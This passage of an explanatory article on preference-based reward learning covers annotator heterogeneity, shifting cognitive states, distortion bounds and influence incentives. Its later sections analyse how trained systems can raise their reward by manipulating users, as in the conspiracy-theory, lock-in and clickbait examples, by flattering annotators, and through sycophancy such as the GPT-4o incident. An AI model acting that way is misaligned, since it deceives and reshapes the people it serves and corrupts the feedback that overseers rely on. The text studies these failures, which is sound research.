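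| A month | 48% | 32% | 0.32 |
| Three months | 48% | 32% | 0.32 |

Of the possible 0.96, 0.20 is inconsistency within an hour, 0.44 fades over the following month, and 0.32 lasts for at least three months. Because the last column levels off, the part that fades seems to come from temporary moods and circumstances, while people's underlying leans stay stable. If the column kept falling, those leans would probably be drifting.

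A third answer from each person checks the stability assumption more directly. If leans are stable and answers are independent, exactly half of the people who switched between their first and second answers should repeat their second answer on the third date, whatever the mix of leans. Under those assumptions, the order of a person's answers doesn't affect their probability, so A, B, A is as likely as B, A, A, and B, A, B is as likely as A, B, B.

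If clearly more than half give the second answer again, many of them have made a lasting change, or were in a state that lasted from the second date to the third. If fewer than half do, the answers may follow a cycle, such as one between weekdays and weekends. Keswani and colleagues repeated the same kidney decisions in up to five sessions, so their data would allow this check, at least over two weeks.

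### From choices to average utility

τ describes how people's choices differ, but a developer may also want to know how much better one response is than another on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that no method can reliably rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues had shown this for people who always pick the response they value more. The newer result covers any choice rule in which probabilities vary continuously with utility. It assumes at least two responses and two types of people, and a sample size that doesn't depend on how much people differ.

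One proof starts with any population, multiplies everyone's utilities by 100, and adds 99 indifferent people for each original member. Average utilities stay the same, but 99% of the comparisons are now coin tosses. With larger multiples, the data become almost pure noise. The original population could have had any ranking, so a method would have to recover every possible ranking from practically the same data.

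However, *The Sign Estimator* (El Gadarri, Aouad and Farias, 2025) shows that changing the loss function is enough to recover the ranking by average utility, under assumptions described there as mild. Those assumptions have to exclude cases like the earlier one, in which a minority cares much more than the majority, because changing the loss function can't recover how strongly people feel if the data don't record it.

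Shirali and colleagues also considered a more modest goal, estimating how much the utility difference between two responses varies across people, which would let a developer partly correct the usual fit. They proved that no M-estimator can consistently estimate this variance without information about who gave which label. An M-estimator is any method that minimises a sum of losses, one for each data point, and this includes ordinary reward-model training. With enough data, its result depends only on the population's average choice probabilities. A population split 50–50 between A and B might consist entirely of people who are indifferent, or half might value A by 2 points more and half value B by 2 points more. The variance is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second.

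Two labels from the same person make an approximate estimate possible. When nobody abstains, their formula amounts to

variance ≈ (τ/4) / σ′(d)²,

where d is the average difference in utility and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. To see what this adds, take the population in which half the people choose A about 88% of the time and half about 32%. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, A is better by 0.63 on average. The usual fit sees only the 60–40 split and gives 0.41. Adding the variance term raises this to 0.64.

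The correction can be less accurate when people differ greatly, because the higher-order terms it leaves out matter more. The other population with τ = 0.32 would get the same corrected value of 0.64, although a third of its members never change their answer and may have preferences of almost any strength.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, asked how many times each person must answer the same question to get the ranking right. The number grows like log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, and they proved that no method can improve on this rate. A simple approach that fits each person's utilities within known limits and then averages them needs a number of answers that grows like 1/Δ².

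One of their better methods estimates a person's utility difference between A and B as (H(W) − H(L))/η, where W and L are the numbers of times the person chose A and B, H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, and η is the choice sharpness. It then averages these estimates over people. In the earlier case, 80% of people prefer X by 1 point and 20% prefer Y by 10 points, so Y is better on average. If η = 1, someone in the minority chooses Y almost every time, so after k answers their estimate is about H(k), which grows slowly. With 30 answers per person, the averaged estimates still slightly favor X, and with 31 they favor Y.

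The method assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known η, that utilities lie within fixed limits, and that repeated answers are independent. Anyone is unlikely to give 31 independent answers to the same question, because people will remember their earlier answers if asked again soon and may have changed if asked months later. Ordinary datasets also have far fewer answers per person. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

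### Linked answers and three-way choices

Developers may have goals other than maximizing average utility. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about equality would choose the first. One comparison per person isn't enough to make that choice, because the data would look the same whether everyone was indifferent or half the people strongly preferred one response and half strongly preferred the other.

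Two comparisons per person can be enough to reveal the whole distribution of types, and the second doesn't have to repeat the first. According to Halpern and colleagues, two papers found this under mild structural conditions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, studied people whose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features and whose choices follow Bradley–Terry. Ge and colleagues, in a separate paper from their work on unanimity, assumed that people always choose the response they value more. With that distribution, a developer could optimise for the average, for equality or for any other measure of welfare.

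Linking each person's answers shows which preferences occur together. Suppose half of all annotators choose a short response over a long one, and half choose a formal response over a casual one. If each person answers only one of these questions, we can't tell whether the people who like short responses are the same people who like formal ones. We can find out by asking each person both questions and linking their answers.

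Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also reveal more than asking them to compare pairs. Suppose half the population ranks A, B, C from best to worst and the other half ranks C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. But when people pick a favorite from all three, nobody in the divided population picks B, while a third of people would if the six rankings were equally common. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, in a model where choices come from hidden utilities, best-of-three questions identify people's preferences essentially completely under suitable structural conditions.

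Some developers already collect more information about preferences than they use. The rankings that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT show which response a person preferred out of any three they ranked, but the loss used only separate pairs and didn't account for their coming from the same person.

These results about linked and three-way answers treat a type as fixed. If a developer collects all of a person's answers in one sitting, the type is that person in their current cognitive state. In the divided population above, the rankings that put A first and those that put C first could come from the same people on different days. Best-of-three questions would reveal both rankings and how common each is, but the developer would need to ask the same people again, and record the dates, to learn whether the rankings belong to different people.

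## Which of a person's changing states the reward stands for

Suppose the developer asks the same people again, records the dates, and learns that Alice prefers the vegetable stew when rested on Sunday and the burger when tired on Friday. An assistant planning her dinners for the week still needs one total score for each plan, but she would score the plans differently in each state. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model in which the developer must explicitly choose between the preferences a person has in different states.

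### A decision process with several reward functions

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a situation s and takes an action a, which leads with some probability to a new situation s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives the step a number, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total over all H steps. A dynamic-reward decision process (DR-MDP) adds the person's cognitive state. It has five parts:

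- S, the possible situations (for a chatbot, the conversation so far).
- Θ, the possible cognitive states of the person.
- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that s and θ turn into s′ and θ′ after action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for every θ.

The reward function R_θ is whatever the best available method would learn from a person in state θ. It therefore reflects the person's hunger, mood and false beliefs, unless the method can separate these from preferences. Carroll and colleagues think changes in these factors generally shouldn't count as changes in reward, but doubt that anyone can reliably remove their influence.

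Each reward function scores every event, including events that happen while the person is in another state. When Alice told her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, she was judging evenings on which she would want something else. Here are some invented scores:

| | Stew | Burger |
|---|---|---|
| Alice when rested | 3 | 0 |
| Alice when tired | 0 | 2 |

Assume that she applies these scores to dinner on either day, and that what she eats doesn't affect her state. By her rested scores, the best plan is stew on both days, with a total of 6. By her tired scores, it is a burger on both days, with a total of 4, so no plan is best by both sets. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy has the highest expected total under every reward function that can occur. Scores can differ without making a process ambiguous. If Alice had rated the stew 3 when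 rested and 1 when tired, and the burger 0 both times, stew on both days would be best by both sets.

A developer who treats θ as part of the situation still has to choose which of Alice's states should count. A single reward function could then give 3 for stew on a rested evening and 2 for a burger on a tired one, but a developer who uses it has already assumed that only Alice's state at dinner should count, and has ignored what she thought on Sunday about eating a burger on Friday. Carroll and colleagues prove that a developer can rewrite a DR-MDP with any chosen objective as an ordinary decision process, by storing the whole history in the situation and giving the total as reward at the end. Since this works for every objective, it gives no reason to prefer one.

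The formal structure may not settle which of a person's states should count either. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired on her couch and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she approves of the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Many people would side with Diana's view after exercise. But the same transitions and rewards also describe a system that turns a man into a conspiracy theorist who then approves of the change, and most people would side with his earlier self. A rule that uses only the transitions and rewards has to treat both cases alike. A fuller description might separate them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could include everything relevant.

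### Four objectives

Write θ_t for the person's state at step t, so θ_0 is the state at the start and θ_H the state at the end. Four of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ only in the state that judges each step:

- Real-time reward, Σ R_θ_t(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), uses the person's state at that step.
- Final reward, Σ R_θ_H(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), uses the state at the end for every step.
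- Initial reward, Σ R_θ_0(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), uses the state at the start for every step.
- Privileged reward, Σ R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_t+1), uses one state θ* that the developer treats as authoritative.

If Alice is rested on Sunday, tired on Friday and still tired when the week ends, her four possible plans get these totals:

| Sunday, Friday | Real-time | Final | Initial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stew, stew | 3 | 0 | 6 |
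| Stew, burger | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Burger, stew | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Burger, burger | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A different plan scores highest under each objective. Under the real-time objective, the best plan is stew and then a burger. Most people would probably expect a considerate assistant to choose it, but it isn't Alice's favorite plan for the week in either state.

Privileged reward gives the same totals as initial reward if θ* is rested Alice, and the same as final reward if θ* is tired Alice. θ* could also be a state she will never be in. Carroll and colleagues put two philosophical ideals in this category: Firth's ideal observer, who knows everything relevant and is impartial, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A developer can't collect comparisons from anyone in such a state.

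(The other four objectives include myopic reward, which uses the person's current state but counts only the next step.)

### When a learned reward matches one kind of state

Ordinary reward modelling doesn't represent θ at all. Carroll and colleagues nevertheless argue, in an appendix, that training on a learned reward can amount to pursuing one of these objectives. They make three assumptions:

1. The situation reveals the state. The reward model's input is enough to work out θ for the person giving feedback. In terms of the mixture weights, all the weight for a given situation falls on one cognitive state.
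2. People change in the same way. Any two people in the same situation and the same cognitive state have the same chances of moving to each possible next one, so the system doesn't need to know which person it is dealing with.
3. Training covers the states met later. The feedback and the policy training include enough situations and states for the results to carry over to new users.

Satisfying the second assumption can make the first harder to satisfy. Suppose Alice recovers from a tiring week overnight and her brother needs three days. A developer could satisfy the second assumption by including speed of recovery in θ, but the situation would then have to reveal that speed too.

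Under these assumptions, the objective depends on the state people were in when they gave their feedback. Carroll and colleagues work through three cases, which they don't claim are exhaustive.

In the first case, feedback comes from the person's current state. Alice rates each dinner as she eats it, so the reward model can learn that stew is worth 3 on a rested Sunday and a burger 2 on a tired Friday. It never learns what she thinks on Sunday about Friday's burger, because she isn't asked to rate it then. Training a policy to maximise the total of these scores optimises real-time reward.

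In the second case, the trajectory (the full record of situations, states and actions) determines which of the person's states the feedback comes from. If Alice rates the whole week at its end, the feedback comes from her final state, θ_H, and the objective is final reward. Sunday's stew is then worth 3 if she ends the week rested and 0 if she ends it tired. If the feedback comes from the state at the start of each trajectory, the objective is initial reward by the same argument.

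The third case uses one fixed state, whatever happens in the trajectory. On one restful Sunday, Alice might fill in a questionnaire about dinners on all kinds of days. Every score then reflects her state that Sunday, even when the policy is choosing her dinner months later.

Carroll and colleagues call their proof informal and say technical precision was not their main aim. The proof assumes that the person reports a numerical reward directly, which is an important simplification because comparisons provide less information. If we add 10 to both of Alice's scores when she is tired, the Bradley–Terry model makes exactly the same predictions, because she only ever compares two dinners while in the same state. But the total over a week would rise by 10 for every evening she is tired, so a policy that could influence her sleep would get a higher total by keeping her tired.

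Comparisons within each situation therefore can't determine real-time reward when the system can affect the person's state. The developer also needs a way to put scores from different states on one scale. This problem doesn't arise when the developer optimizes each response separately, because a constant added to the scores of all responses to the same prompt cancels out.

### Live, retrospective and advance feedback

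With these reservations, the timing of the feedback and the span of the training objective suggest a classification:

| When the user gives feedback | What training maximises | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| After each reply | Total over the conversation | Real-time reward |
| After each reply | Score of the next reply | Myopic reward |
| Once, at the end of the conversation | Total over the conversation | Final reward |
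| Once, before training | Total over later conversations | Initial reward |

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are the clearest example of real-time reward. Their reward is usually engagement, such as clicks, and each click reflects the user's state at that moment.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe live feedback from users of the chatbot Meta AI, who can press on a reply to add a heart. Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, given the prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. It then trained the policy by sampling four candidate replies at a time and favoring the one with the highest score. Although the ratings were live, the objective was closer to myopic than to real-time reward, because it didn't add up scores over a conversation.

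The ratings also come from unrepresentative moments. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. They often did so to end a conversation warmly, and especially in conversations about recommendations, personal writing or a bond with the AI. Every reply without a heart counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it or just didn't react. The score therefore reflects both how much users liked a reply and whether they were inclined to give a heart at that moment.

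*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) develops algorithms that learn from a retrospective rating, a preference given at the end of a whole conversation, on the grounds that the effect of a single reply may not be apparent straight away. This matches final reward, but the developer still has to decide which moment counts as the end.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much that decision can matter. They asked 200 people to shop with help from a chatbot that could see product features the shoppers couldn't. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shoppers rated the service on a five-point scale after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

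| How the researchers trained the chatbot | Rating after the decision | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| On immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 |
| On feedback given after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 |

Both ratings are retrospective, but reward models trained on them would be very different. The first rating slightly favors the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and the second favors the other chatbot by more than a point. The shoppers' tastes presumably hadn't changed between the two ratings, but their beliefs had, and beliefs are part of θ. In this case the later state is clearly the better one to judge from, since by then the shopper knows what they bought. But a later state isn't always better informed. Alice may know nothing about burgers on Friday night that she didn't know on Sunday.

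Carroll and colleagues illustrate a reward learned in advance with a hypothetical therapy chatbot. The developer learns a personal reward model from a user called Charlie, then trains the chatbot to maximise that reward over long simulated conversations. This can lock in Charlie's early preferences, because the reward reflects his state at the start even when it is applied to conversations that take place after he has changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same point about assistants that learn only from a user's history, which give all the weight to the user's past selves and none to future ones.

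Carroll and colleagues offer initial reward as one reading of reward modelling, but it fits the original proposal by Leike and colleagues poorly. Leike and colleagues wanted the user to keep giving feedback while the agent trained, partly because agents learn to exploit a frozen reward model. If the developer pools this feedback, the reward reflects many of the user's states between the start of training and the present. Initial reward also doesn't fit a borrowed reward model, like the one Amazon used. Such a model is fixed in advance, but it reflects other people's states, so privileged reward describes it better.

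All of these arrangements also assume that a person in a given state has one evaluation to report. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people hold immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values at the same time, and that these can conflict. The preferences people express also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose, rate or price the options. On Friday evening Alice may want the burger and also want to be someone who eats stew. A heart button would probably record the first desire and a questionnaire about her goals the second, even if she used both within a minute.

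### Tokens or conversation turns

Carroll and colleagues list standard language model training under both final reward and myopic reward, depending on what counts as one time step.

If each token is a step, a 300-token response is a trajectory of 300 steps, and the annotator's state can shift a little at each one. The annotator judges the response from their state after reading it, so this is final reward. Carroll and colleagues admit that this interpretation stretches the idea of changing preferences. This interpretation also requires every annotator to start each response in the same state, perhaps because the guidelines put them in the same frame of mind. That is hard to believe when annotators compare two responses, since they start the second having just read the first.

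If each conversation turn is a step, the whole response is a single action. Training usually doesn't account for later turns, so the reward is myopic. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) reports that most methods of training on preferences treat every task as a single turn, even a long dialogue. The simplest way to do this is to train on the last turn and supply the earlier ones as context.

The data, the loss and the trained model are the same whether we treat each token or each turn as a step, but the choice determines which changes in a person we can describe. With tokens as steps, we can describe how a flattering first sentence affects an annotator's judgement of the rest of the response. Describing how a user comes to rely on the chatbot over twenty replies requires treating each turn as a step, and a myopic objective ignores how such a change affects later rewards.

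### Feedback from someone else

In the examples with Alice and Charlie, the person who gives the feedback is also the person the system serves. Leike and colleagues also assumed this. In paid annotation, they are usually different people. If an annotator called Ben judges a conversation in which Alice asks for dinner ideas, his score comes from his own state, which the conversation doesn't reveal. The score isn't R_θ for any state of Alice's. Ben can try to judge what would be good for her, but the reward model then learns his estimate. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, the clips of robots and games contained no people.

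Carroll and colleagues suggest that a weaker assumption may be enough. If every annotator starts each item in the same state and forms an opinion while going through it, a policy can still learn which behaviour annotators score highest on average when they judge it in their final states. The policy doesn't need to observe those states, because it receives the scores. The objective would then resemble final reward, with the annotator in place of the user. For the robot experiments, this reading also requires each clip to cover a whole trajectory, but the clips lasted only one or two seconds.

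Some systems combine feedback from users and annotators. Alongside the reward model for hearts, Meta used two reward models trained on annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each of the three had its own set of prompts during policy training, so the chatbot learned from users' states on some prompts and from annotators' states on others, in proportions that Meta set by hand.

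### When the situation doesn't reveal the state

The first assumption is the weakest of the three, even when people rate their own conversations. Suppose the reward model's input includes the day of the week, and Alice is tired on 70% of Friday evenings and 10% of other evenings. She always picks the stew when rested and the burger when tired. She therefore picks the stew on 30% of Fridays, and its fitted score for Fridays is 0.85 below the burger's. On other days she picks it 90% of the time, and its score is 2.2 above the burger's. Adding the day makes the reward model more accurate, but each score still mixes her two states. On the 30% of Fridays when she is rested, the burger still gets the higher score, although she would pick the stew.

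A longer record, like the one a recommender system keeps, would help. If Alice wrote "it's been a long day" always and only when she was tired, her messages would reveal her state completely. But the assumption requires the record to reveal every aspect of θ that affects the feedback, and some aspects may not show up in it.

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people sometimes chose a different patient when shown the same facts again. A reward model that received only those facts would have to give the same scores each time. Some of the changes may have been slips, so the study doesn't measure how often people's preferences actually changed.

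When the assumptions fail, the learned reward is again a mixture of people and states. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can still treat any fixed mixture as a privileged reward, as if it came from a single state θ*. That state may be unreachable, meaning no policy could bring a person into it.

In the earlier example with three dinners, 60% of Alice's judgements came from rested evenings, and the fitted reward ranked the omelette first, the stew second and the burger last. Alice doesn't hold this ranking in either state, but a policy trained on that reward would act as if she always held it.

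A privileged reward isn't harmful in itself, and the omelette may be a sensible dinner. But nobody chose this θ* as a good basis for judging. It came from the proportion of judgements that Alice happened to give while rested. Carroll and colleagues therefore think such a mixture is unlikely to balance a person's states correctly unless the developer designs it to, and they regard the neater correspondences with real-time, final and initial reward as favorable readings of current practice.

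## What training a policy against the mixed score does

How much a badly mixed score matters depends on how hard the developer trains the policy to raise it. In the exact solution given earlier, a response's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(β × score), where β is the tilt strength. Take the three responses whose fitted scores were 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, and suppose the starting model produces each of them a third of the time:

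| Tilt strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| β = 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| β = 3 | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| β = 10 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

In the data behind these scores, 60% of judgements favour A over B. Gentle training makes A slightly more common, because it mostly moves probability away from C. Harder training nearly eliminates A, because β multiplies B's small lead in score. If the responses are Alice's dinners, an assistant trained with β = 10 recommends the omelette 95% of the time, although she preferred the stew 60% of the times she was asked.

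The starting model can delay this. If it had produced A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, the trained policy would still produce A 92% of the time at β = 1. At β = 10, B would overtake A, at 54%. Halpern and colleagues point out that training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that is larger for responses with higher Borda scores, so B always gains on A.

Training amplifies temporary influences on annotators in the same way. In a hypothetical example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, strain among some annotators leads a comforting response to score 0.12 higher than the alternative. If a policy initially gave the two responses equally often, training it with β = 10 would make it give the comforting one 77% of the time.

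### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how far a policy trained on comparisons can fall short of the best average utility. They scale everyone's utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and assume that a person prefers response X to response Y with probability

σ(η × (u(X) − u(Y))).

The choice sharpness η measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. If someone picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6.

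A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half of what it could have had. The bounds assume unlimited data:

| Method | Distortion for large η | At η = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | at least about η/2 | at least 2.3 |
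| RLHF with no penalty for moving from the starting model | between about η and about η²/4 | between 2.3 and 5.5 |
| RLHF that must stay near the starting model | grows at least exponentially with η | – |
| The same, if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently | no upper limit | no upper limit |

The loss in the first row occurs because the logistic curve flattens out for large differences, so a strong preference affects the data less than its strength would justify. Suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With η = 4.6, every response, including the special one, wins half of its comparisons. The data therefore don't distinguish the special response from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. With many responses to choose from,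 a method using this data would almost never find it.

RLHF can lose more than this. Missing information doesn't explain all of the loss, because Nash learning, a method that doesn't fit a score, achieves the bound in the first row even when it has to stay near the starting model.

The exponential result may seem surprising, since the penalty is meant to make training safer. It arises when annotators compare different responses from those the starting model produces. The proof uses three responses, and a version with η = 4.6 is easy to check:

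| | Value to 96% of people | Value to 4% of people | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Z is the best response by far. Suppose it also comes up 200 times as often as X or Y when the developer draws responses to compare. Nearly all the data on X and Y then come from comparisons with Z. X wins 4.6% of these and Y wins 4.9%, because a few people strongly favor Y. Y therefore gets a higher score than X, although X wins 70% of the rare direct comparisons between them.

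Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, this error would be harmless, because the policy would learn to produce Z. But suppose the starting model produces X and Y equally often and almost never produces Z. A policy that must stay close to that model can produce Z only rarely, but it can shift freely between X and Y. It shifts to Y, so people get an average of 0.04 when they could have had 0.21. In a similar construction with η = 10, the average is 500 times lower than it could have been.

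A developer who borrows a reward model, as Amazon's team did, risks some mismatch of this kind, though probably a much milder one. Meta reduced the risk by drawing new responses from its latest model for each batch of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues know that the distortion can reach about η when all the compared responses come from the starting model, but they leave open whether it can be larger.

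These bounds describe populations chosen to make a method fail, so we can infer little from them about typical populations. If everyone had the same utilities, for example, the fit would rank the responses correctly. Measuring the typical loss would require knowing people's utilities, which we can't infer from comparisons. The ratio also depends on where zero sits on the utility scale. Adding 1 to every utility in the last table would change nobody's choices but would shrink the loss from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.2.

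### When the policy can change the person

So far the policy has adapted to a fixed mixture of preferences. A policy that interacts with people over time may also be able to raise its score by changing them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and gives the first one a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives each further one a reward of +100. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his original views. Take doing nothing to be worth 0 to him in either state. Over five steps, starting from his original views, the totals are:

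| | Real-time reward | Initial reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show conspiracy theories | 300 | −500 | 500 |
| Always do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's views at that step, so it counts his objection once and his later approval four times. Final reward doesn't count his objection at all, so it favors converting him even if there is only one step. Only initial reward, which scores every step by his original views, favors leaving him alone.

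Learning the reward first and then freezing it works for Bob only because the developer met him before he saw any conspiracy theories. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when he gave his feedback, the frozen reward would be +100 for every conspiracy theory, and the best policy would keep showing them to him. If he later recovered by chance and asked the system to stop, the best policy under that reward would ignore him and convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories in each round.

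A pooled reward can entrench a majority view across a whole group. Suppose many people like Bob give feedback, and 40% of them are already conspiracy theorists. Showing a theory then scores 0.41 below doing nothing, because the other 60% prefer that the policy do nothing. If the share of conspiracy theorists rises to 60% before the next round of feedback, showing a theory scores 0.41 above doing nothing, and training pushes the policy to convert the remaining 40%.

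A policy trained on a frozen reward can also push people into a state in which they reject the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate it and give each further step of that life a reward of −10.

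The best policy by Derek's initial reward is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him. This would remain the best policy if we changed the −10 to −1,000, because initial reward ignores his later misery. Optimising initial reward can therefore be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward. An assistant that keeps someone permanently unhappy in pursuit of a goal they have given up seems hard to defend. Some people would still side with the younger Derek, since an ambition can be worth pursuing even if it makes someone unhappy.

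The same can happen with any fixed reward, including a mixture that doesn't match anyone's state. The policy learns whatever behavior raises the score, and that behavior may change the preferences that the score came from.

### Influence incentives and the horizon

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an AI system that does nothing. Without the system, a person would go through some sequence of cognitive states, with certain probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it changes those probabilities:

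P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π*) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | inaction), for every optimal policy π*.

Under real-time reward, Bob's system has no incentive to influence him over two steps, because converting him gives −100 + 100 = 0, which is no better than doing nothing. Over three or more steps, it does have an incentive to influence him. Lock-in also counts as influence, since Bob would have recovered if the system had done nothing.

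The definition covers good influence as well as bad. For example, a tutor who explains fractions changes a student's cognitive state, which is what a tutor is for. The meaning of "doing nothing" is also unclear when someone has asked a chatbot a question. Finally, an incentive is a property of the best policies, which real training may not find.

Carroll and colleagues proved that over long enough periods, real-time reward creates influence incentives under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers a simplified, deterministic world in which a person starts with one reward function and switches permanently to a second only if the system takes a particular action. The person judges each step by the reward function they have at the time. If the best long-run average reward per step that the system could earn is higher with the switch than without it, every optimal policy causes the switch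 once the horizon, the number of steps that training takes into account, is long enough.

Influencing a person can raise the system's total score because the system loses points once and gains them at every later step. If changing someone loses 100 points and then gains 1 point per step, the system makes up the loss after 100 steps. The person may be no better off in any ordinary sense, because the gain could come entirely from their having become easier to please.

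A short horizon removes some of these incentives. A system can't learn a plan that takes ten steps if training only counts rewards over five, and some plans it could learn would no longer raise the score in time. But a short horizon also hides the later harm from influence. Suppose a good recommendation is worth 2 points to a user each time. The first clickbait item is worth 3, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and everything after it is worth 1. The example is from Carroll and colleagues, though these numbers are invented. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait. Over ten steps, good recommendations earn 20 points, while starting with clickbait earns 12. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

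Therefore, no single horizon prevents every kind of influence. Most language models are trained on one response at a time, which rules out plans that take several responses, but a response can still influence the person before they judge it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training could lead a model to win annotators over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

### Flattery in trained systems

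Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the exact condition under which policy training increases it. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p. Write m₁ for the average of exp(β × score) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ for the same average over its correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreeing is

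p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀).

The agreement rate rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and agreeing responses all score 0.5 higher than corrections, training with β = 1 raises the rate to 29%, and training with β = 5 raises it to 75%.

Whether training makes agreement more or less common can also depend on β. Suppose every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −1, and the tenth scores 3. Agreeing responses score worse on average, at −0.6, and training with β = 0.2 makes agreement rarer. With β = 1, training gives the rare high-scoring responses enough extra weight to make agreement more common. A developer who tested only the model trained with β = 0.2 would wrongly conclude that training with β = 1 also makes agreement rarer.

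Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models give higher scores to responses that agree with a mistaken user than to responses that correct the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

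They then generated several responses per prompt from an ordinary chat model and kept the one with the highest score, which has a similar effect to training the policy. Choosing from more responses made the final answer more sycophantic on the large minority of prompts where scores favored agreement, and more accurate on the rest, where it corrected the user.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer a response that confirms it. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, user feedback is riskier than feedback from paid annotators.

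OpenAI had a problem with user feedback in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how memory worked, and used fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. By adding the ratings, OpenAI gave more weight to users' judgements at the moment of reading a reply.

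Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. Those signals included thumbs-up rates, the same kind of data that the update had added to training, so they were a poor way to detect a model that had learned to win approval too easily.

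OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The company said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should reveal the harm done by flattery, as it does with clickbait. But a system can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people, so the new objective could create incentives that the old one lacked.

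In the GPT-4o case, flattery reached a very large number of users. OpenAI gave its own diagnosis of the cause but did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the user ratings. The case also does not show that any user's preferences changed, because the ratings could have had the same effect on training if everyone's taste for praise had stayed the same.

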